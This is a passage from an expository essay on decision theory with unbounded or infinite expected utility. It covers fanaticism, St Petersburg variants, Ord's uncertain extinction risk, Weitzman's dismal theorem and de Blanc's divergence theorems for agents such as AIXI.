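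Russell repairs the argument with Savage's weaker sure-thing principle, which covers only finitely many answers. Together with stochastic dominance, the irrelevance of a known past and some assumptions about comparing and compensating for outcomes, this principle implies fanaticism about either gains or losses. For example, suppose n happy lives have a utility of −2⁻ⁿ, so that 0, 1 and 2 lives have utilities of −1, −1/2 and −1/4. Adding a known number of past lives multiplies all the utilities by the same factor, so the rankings stay the same. Gains are limited because utility never reaches 0, but losses have no limit. If each unhappy life counts as −1 happy lives, one has a utility of −2 and twenty have a utility of −1,048,576. A one-in-a-million chance of twenty unhappy lives is then worse than one unhappy life for certain.

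Anyone who rejects both kinds of fanaticism has to deny one of these premises. If the utility of the total is bounded, what happened in ancient Egypt can affect what we should do now. Ignoring very improbable outcomes violates the sure-thing principle. Using stochastic dominance alone leaves most gambles unranked. Russell thinks it is too early to be confident in any of these views. That seems fair, since each is consistent but has implications that almost nobody would accept if they considered them in isolation.

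### A rescue with two islands

Kowalczyk's own argument for fanaticism uses a rescue case and does not depend on distant galaxies. A volcano threatens two islands, and the captain of a rescue boat can head for only one of them. She is certain to reach the small island, where one person lives. She can reach the large island, where four people live, only if the sea is calm, which has a probability of 1/3.

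Suppose first that she doesn't know who is on which island, and that each of the five is equally likely to be the one on the small island. Heading for the small island gives each of them a 3/15 chance of survival, and heading for the large island gives each a 4/15 chance, so the large island seems the better choice. Learning who is where shouldn't change this, because the number of survivors in each state of the sea stays the same.

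With n people on the small island, m on the large one and a probability p of calm, the same reasoning favours the large island whenever pm > n. If one person is on the small island, two million are on the large one, and the chance of calm is one in a million, the captain should leave the one person to die. That gives each person about a one-in-a-million chance of survival instead of one in two million.

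Each person gets a better chance of survival, so the argument doesn't depend on weighing a small chance of a large benefit against a small but certain one. Someone who puts a limit on the value of saving lives has to deny that giving everyone a better chance is better overall. She can reply that everyone's chances depend on the same sea, so heading for the large island will almost certainly save nobody. But she would then be refusing a choice that everyone in danger would ask her to make before knowing where they were.

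Kowalczyk's principles conflict if infinitely many people are in danger, as with Hong and Russell's hotel guests, because one method can give everyone a better chance of survival even though another always saves just as many people. Limiting the principles to finitely many people doesn't affect the islands, and it removes the conflict, as shown by a ranking Kowalczyk describes that satisfies all the principles in finite cases.

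### St Petersburg populations

Goodsell proves that a similar conflict arises for choices that determine who will exist. The conflict involves Anteriority, which implies that two prospects are equally good if each possible person is equally likely to exist in both and, if they exist, has the same chances of each level of welfare. Suppose a fair coin first lands heads on toss n, and a separate coin determines where new people appear, all with equally good lives.

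| | Separate coin: heads | Separate coin: tails |
|---|---|---|
| One planet | 2ⁿ people on Jupiter | 2ⁿ people on Saturn |
| Both or neither | Nobody | 2ⁿ people on each planet |

Each possible person has the same chance of existing in both rows, so Anteriority makes the rows equally good. But the chances of each total are different:

| Probability | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | ... |
|---|---|---|---|---|
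| One planet | 2 | 4 | 8 | ... |
| Both or neither | 0 | 4 | 8 | ... |

If adding two good lives to an empty world makes it better, and it doesn't matter which people exist, the first row is better by stochastic dominance. This holds even if the total value of a world is limited, because the argument depends only on the first two lives making some difference.

Goodsell gives up Anteriority, and so accepts that a choice can matter even when it leaves every possible person's chances unchanged. Suppose Saturn's representative has already arranged for people to appear there on tails, and Jupiter's representative has to choose heads or tails. Her choice decides between the two rows, so the better choice depends on what Saturn's representative has done, although neither planet affects the other. Goodsell concludes that the objection about ancient Egypt, which Wilkinson uses against critics of fanaticism,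 is not decisive.

Limiting Anteriority to finitely many possible people avoids this contradiction, but another appears if there is no limit on how well a life can go. Suppose Ann and Bob each receive the payoff of one St Petersburg game as welfare. As in Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane's example, they could swap their tickets for the pair that depends on a separate coin. Each has the same chances either way, so Anteriority implies that the two arrangements are equally good, but the swap raises their combined welfare by 2 whatever happens. We could avoid this contradiction by denying that the value of an outcome is the sum of people's welfare, or by limiting how good or bad each life can be. Goodsell shows that with such a limit on each life, the restricted principle is consistent with stochastic dominance, even if total value has no limit.

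## Whether anyone faces such a tree

Most of the trees so far are thought experiments. Someone who never faces one could let utility be unbounded, fold back her own trees as usual, and ignore Lin's tickets and the devil's trades. Several decision theorists have taken roughly this view. The view is easier to defend when the infinite values come from a game that somebody has to offer than when infinite expectations come from ordinary uncertainty.

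### No bank is unlimited

Jeffrey objects that no bank could honour the St Petersburg game. Buffon and Fontaine raised similar objections in the eighteenth century, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A finite bank has the same effect as a ceiling on utility. If the bank holds 2⁴⁰ units, or about a trillion, the game is worth only 41 units.

Jeffrey also considered a government that prints whatever it owes. He argued that a "billion billion dollar bill" would cause so much inflation that the game would presumably still have finite expected utility.

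One reply is that the bank can toss the coin first and raise the money afterwards, since the player is certain to win a finite amount. The prizes also don't have to be money. Aumann suggested that a ticket might lead to religious, aesthetic or emotional experiences. These replies make the game easier to imagine, but not much more likely, since the bank still can't raise more money than exists.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory excludes the game more simply, because it covers only gambles with finitely many outcomes. But that restriction doesn't show that people never face gambles with infinitely many outcomes.

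The encyclopedia also raises the question of what is wrong with evaluating a highly idealised game that we don't expect to play, and the answer is probably nothing. A theory that can't rank Altadena above Pasadena has a gap even if nobody ever plays either game. That is a good reason to study such games, but it doesn't mean that anyone facing a real decision should worry about them.

### How quickly trust has to fall

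Hájek and Smithson reply that any positive probability that the offer is genuine makes its expected utility infinite. Goodsell points out that the expected utility can be infinite even if the player's trust in the bank falls towards zero as the prize grows, as long as her trust falls slowly enough.

Suppose she thinks the bank would honour a prize of 2ⁿ with probability 1/n. Toss n then adds 1/n to the expected utility, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... grows without limit, although its first million terms add up to only about 14.4. If the probability is 1/n² instead, the whole sum is about 1.64.

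Even 1/n² is far too high a probability for an ordinary bank, because it gives a one in 10,000 chance that the bank would pay 2¹⁰⁰, a number with 31 digits. So Jeffrey is right about ordinary banks. His argument fails if the player also gives a tiny probability, say one in a trillion, to a being who could pay any prize. Goodsell concedes that stories in which coin tosses decide the fate of unlimited numbers of people are very plausible only given "outlandish theological hypotheses", but a person can avoid the problem only by ruling those hypotheses out completely.

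If utility grows with the number of happy lives, Jeffrey's argument requires not only honest bookmakers but also that this number have a finite expected value whatever we do. Goodsell compares the number of happy lives with the total mass of gold in the universe. The two are not so different physically, and inferring from decision theory that the expected mass of gold is finite would be rather optimistic.

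### What a player knows

Hong (2024), in *Know Your Way Out of St. Petersburg*, offers another way to exclude the game. He starts from the ideas that knowledge should guide action and that we know many non-trivial things. Martin Smith also defends the argument. As Goodsell explains it, everything a person knows has probability 1, and she always knows some upper and lower limits on the utility her options could produce.

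Before the tossing starts, for example, a player plausibly knows that the coin won't land tails 100 times in a row. That result then has a probability of exactly 0, not 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, and the game is worth about 100. So she has a reason to ignore small probabilities that doesn't depend on an arbitrary threshold like Buffon's.

Goodsell objects that if the third toss lands heads, the player becomes surer that the coin won't start with 100 tails, which she couldn't do if this already had a probability of 1. It also seems wrong to stake everything on such knowledge.

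A further difficulty arises if infinitely many separate regions of a dartboard each have a positive probability of being hit. A gamble can then pay 1 divided by the probability of the region that the dart hits. Each region adds 1 to the expected utility, which is therefore infinite. To avoid this, Hong could say that finitely many points share all the probability. But then the player should risk everything she has to win a chocolate bar if the dart hits one of those points. He could instead say that nobody can ever offer the gamble, but Goodsell sees no reason why what the player knows about the dart should match the facts about which prizes are available. The dart objection seems the strongest, because it applies even if people know a good deal about coin tosses in advance.

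### An uncertain risk of ending

Ord's example concerns how long the future will last, and it doesn't require anyone to offer anything. Suppose a civilisation has the same probability h of ending each year. Its expected duration is then 1/h years, which is 100 years if h is 1 per cent and a million years if h is one in a million.

Now suppose that h is unknown and equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and K. The expected duration is the average of 1/h over that range. If we leave out values of h below some small number ε, the remaining values contribute

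(1/K) × ∫ (1/h) dh from ε to K = ln(K/ε)/K,

which grows without limit as ε approaches zero. The table shows why when K is 1 per cent.

| Yearly risk of ending | Probability | Contribution to the expected duration |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 1% | 0.9 | 230 years |
| 0.01% to 0.1% | 0.09 | 230 years |
| 0.001% to 0.01% | 0.009 | 230 years |
| ... | ... | ... |

Each row is a tenth as probable as the one above, but the civilisation lasts ten times as long, so every row adds the same amount to the expected duration. The St Petersburg game has the same structure, with a factor of 2 instead of 10. The future is certain to be finite, because h is certain to be above zero, yet its expected duration is infinite. A long record of survival doesn't make the expectation finite, since it makes low risks more probable.

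Ord notes that a declining risk can have the same effect even when we know the risk exactly. If the risk is 1/2 in the first year, 1/3 in the second, 1/4 in the third and so on, the chance of surviving n years is 1/(n + 1). The civilisation will end with probability 1, but the survival chances for all the years add up to infinity.

Limiting the time span removes the problem, and the height of the limit matters surprisingly little. With K at 1 per cent, the expected duration is about 980 years if nothing can last longer than a million years, 1,670 years if the limit is a billion, and 22,600 years if it is 10¹⁰⁰. Capping utility at the value of that many years gives the same figures. An unbounded utility can also remove the problem. If utility is the square root of duration, the uncertain future is as good as about 314 certain years. Menger could always make the expected square root infinite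 by enlarging the prizes, but nobody chooses the prizes here.

The answer is more sensitive to the prior, the probabilities assigned to h before looking at any evidence. The expected duration is infinite if the probability density stays level as h approaches zero, but 200 years if the density falls in proportion to h. The level prior gives a probability of 1 in 10,000 that the yearly risk is below one in a million, and the other prior gives 1 in 100 million. It is hard to imagine evidence that could settle which prior is right.

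Ord doesn't think an infinite mean makes a distribution unrealistic, since every value the distribution can take is finite. He adds that people often replace such distributions with more convenient ones and so underestimate extreme events.

### The dismal theorem

Economists met a related problem in work on climate change. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) considers the present and a future about two centuries away. He sets present consumption at 1 and calls future consumption, after climate damage, C. He asks how much consumption people should give up now for one extra unit that is certain to be available in that future.

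The answer depends on how poor people will be in the future. Weitzman takes the value of a small amount of extra consumption to be proportional to 1/C^η, where C is a person's current consumption and η measures aversion to risk. If η is 2, someone who consumes a tenth as much as a person today values the extra amount 100 times as much.

1. Let Y be the natural logarithm of C. If Y has a normal distribution with a known mean μ and a known spread s, the price of the extra unit is β × exp(−ημ + η²s²/2), where β is a discount for time. This is finite.
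2. In fact, nobody knows s. People have to estimate it from n observations, starting from a prior proportional to 1/sᵏ.
3. Averaging over the possible values of s turns the normal distribution into a Student-t distribution. This has fat tails, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than exponentially. Far from the centre, the probability density of Y = y is proportional to 1/|y| raised to the power n + k.
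4. The value of the extra unit rises exponentially as Y falls. The rise eventually outweighs the fall in probability, so the price is infinite, however many observations there are.

Suppose η is 2 and n + k is 20. When Y falls from −14 to −28, the probability density falls by a factor of about a million, but the value of the extra unit rises by a factor of more than a trillion.

The distribution in step 1 doesn't have to be normal, because Weitzman proves the result for a wide range of distributions. But he states it with a lower limit on consumption, D, below which people die. He derives D from a number λ, which measures how much extra consumption would compensate for a small risk of death. If λ is 100, a one in a thousand risk requires extra consumption of about 0.1. Weitzman proves that the price of the extra unit grows without limit as λ does, and he calls this result the "dismal theorem".

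With a limit, every figure is finite. The next table uses Weitzman's formulas with η = 2 to show how much people should pay to avoid a 0.5 per cent chance of a catastrophe that ends all life.

| λ | Lowest possible consumption | Share of consumption worth paying |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 33% |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 83% |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 98% |

A λ of 100 roughly fits estimates of how people value their own lives. Weitzman thinks the right figure for civilisation, or for life on Earth, is presumably much higher, but nobody knows how much. So most of the difficulty remains even if a finite number replaces infinity.

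Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, replies that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which a wide range of uncertain situations don't meet. Nordhaus (2010) says that these conditions concern the structure of uncertainty and risk aversion. In the model, the price would be finite if s were known, by step 1, or if the value of an extra unit stopped rising as people became poorer.

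Nordhaus nevertheless agrees that Weitzman makes an important point about the choice of distributions, and this part of the argument survives. After many observations, a normal distribution and a Student-t look almost the same except in their tails, where there are hardly any data, yet the normal gives a finite price and the Student-t an infinite one. Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to his particular formal version of them.

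The infinite version is also a poor guide to policy. If cutting emissions leaves s uncertain, the expected loss can be infinite both with and without the cuts, so the calculation gives no reason to prefer either. Weitzman asks how to compare the fat tail of climate change with the fat tails of proposed solutions such as nuclear power and geoengineering, and admits that he doesn't know.

A limit on the time span doesn't help, since the model has only one future date. A lower limit on utility makes the expected loss finite, but it doesn't guarantee a finite price. For example, if utility is the square root of consumption, it can't fall below 0, but its slope grows without limit as consumption approaches 0. Weitzman's limit on consumption does make the price finite. A prior under which large values of s become improbable faster than any power of 1/s can also do this, but the price then depends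 on exactly how fast their probability falls.

### Every computable environment

A person may also be unsure how the world works at all. De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, represents the world as an unknown function. An agent puts in a number and gets out another number, which has some utility. The agent has already tried finitely many inputs and is considering a new one. De Blanc makes three assumptions:

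- The agent gives a positive probability to every computable function that fits the known results. A function is computable if some computer program can calculate it.
- These probabilities don't shrink too fast. Some program can calculate, for each of these functions, a positive number that its probability is never below.
- The size of the utilities, positive or negative, has no limit. Some program can also calculate numbers that these sizes never fall below and that have no limit themselves.

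He proves that the expected utility of every new input then fails to converge. The basic reason is that short programs can produce enormous numbers. Suppose that the output 10 has a probability of one in a thousand, 10¹⁰ one in a million, 10 to the power of 10¹⁰ one in a billion, and so on. If utility equals the output, the first contributes 0.01 to the expected utility, the second contributes 10,000, and the third contributes a number with about ten billion digits.

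A prior could make such outputs far less probable than this, but de Blanc proved that no prior that meets his assumptions can make all of them improbable enough.

1. List all programs in order. Let B(j) be the largest number that any of the first j programs produces from the new input, ignoring programs that never finish.
2. B grows so fast that it exceeds every computable function infinitely often. It resembles the "Busy Beaver" numbers, which no program can calculate.
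3. Turn each program into a hypothesis about the world. The hypothesis repeats all the known results, and for the new input it gives an output whose utility is at least as large in size as the program's number.
4. A program can carry out this conversion. By the second assumption, there is therefore a computable function q such that a hypothesis made from any of the first j programs has a probability of at least 1/q(j).
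5. For infinitely many j, B(j) is at least q(j). The program that produces B(j) then gives a hypothesis with a utility of at least B(j) in size and a probability of at least 1/B(j). It adds at least 1 in size to the sum, and a sum with infinitely many terms of this kind can't converge.

*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extends the result to an agent that acts and observes forever and whose utility depends on the whole sequence of its observations. If some program can verify that utility has no upper limit, every policy has an infinite or undefined expected utility. If a program can also verify that losses have no limit, every policy's expected utility is undefined. The theorem would apply to theoretical designs such as Marcus Hutter's AIXI, which compares policies across all computable environments, if their utility had no limit. More evidence doesn't help.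 Some environments fit everything the agent has seen so far and later bring enormous utility, and evidence that fits a hypothesis perfectly never makes it less probable.

De Blanc thinks limiting utility is perhaps the simplest solution, since every sum then converges. But the answer depends heavily on the limit. In the example with powers of 10, a limit of 10¹⁵ makes the gamble worth about a million, and a limit of 10²⁰ about 100 billion. Limiting the time span doesn't help if a single output can have any utility. But a limited lifetime does help if each observation comes from a finite list, because only finitely many histories are then possible.

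De Blanc also questions whether utility should depend only on observations, which he compares to caring about one's perception of one's family rather than the family itself. The second theorem doesn't apply without that assumption, although a similar one might.

The remaining option is to change the prior. Pascal could protect himself from the mugger by giving every promise of N days a probability below 1/N. De Blanc's assumptions rule out a general policy of this kind, because they imply that infinitely many hypotheses have a probability of at least 1 divided by the size of their utility. Someone with unbounded utility who still wants to follow the policy can give some computable worlds a probability of zero before seeing any evidence against them. Or she can keep every probability positive but let some of them shrink so fast that no program could calculate even a positive lower bound for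 them.
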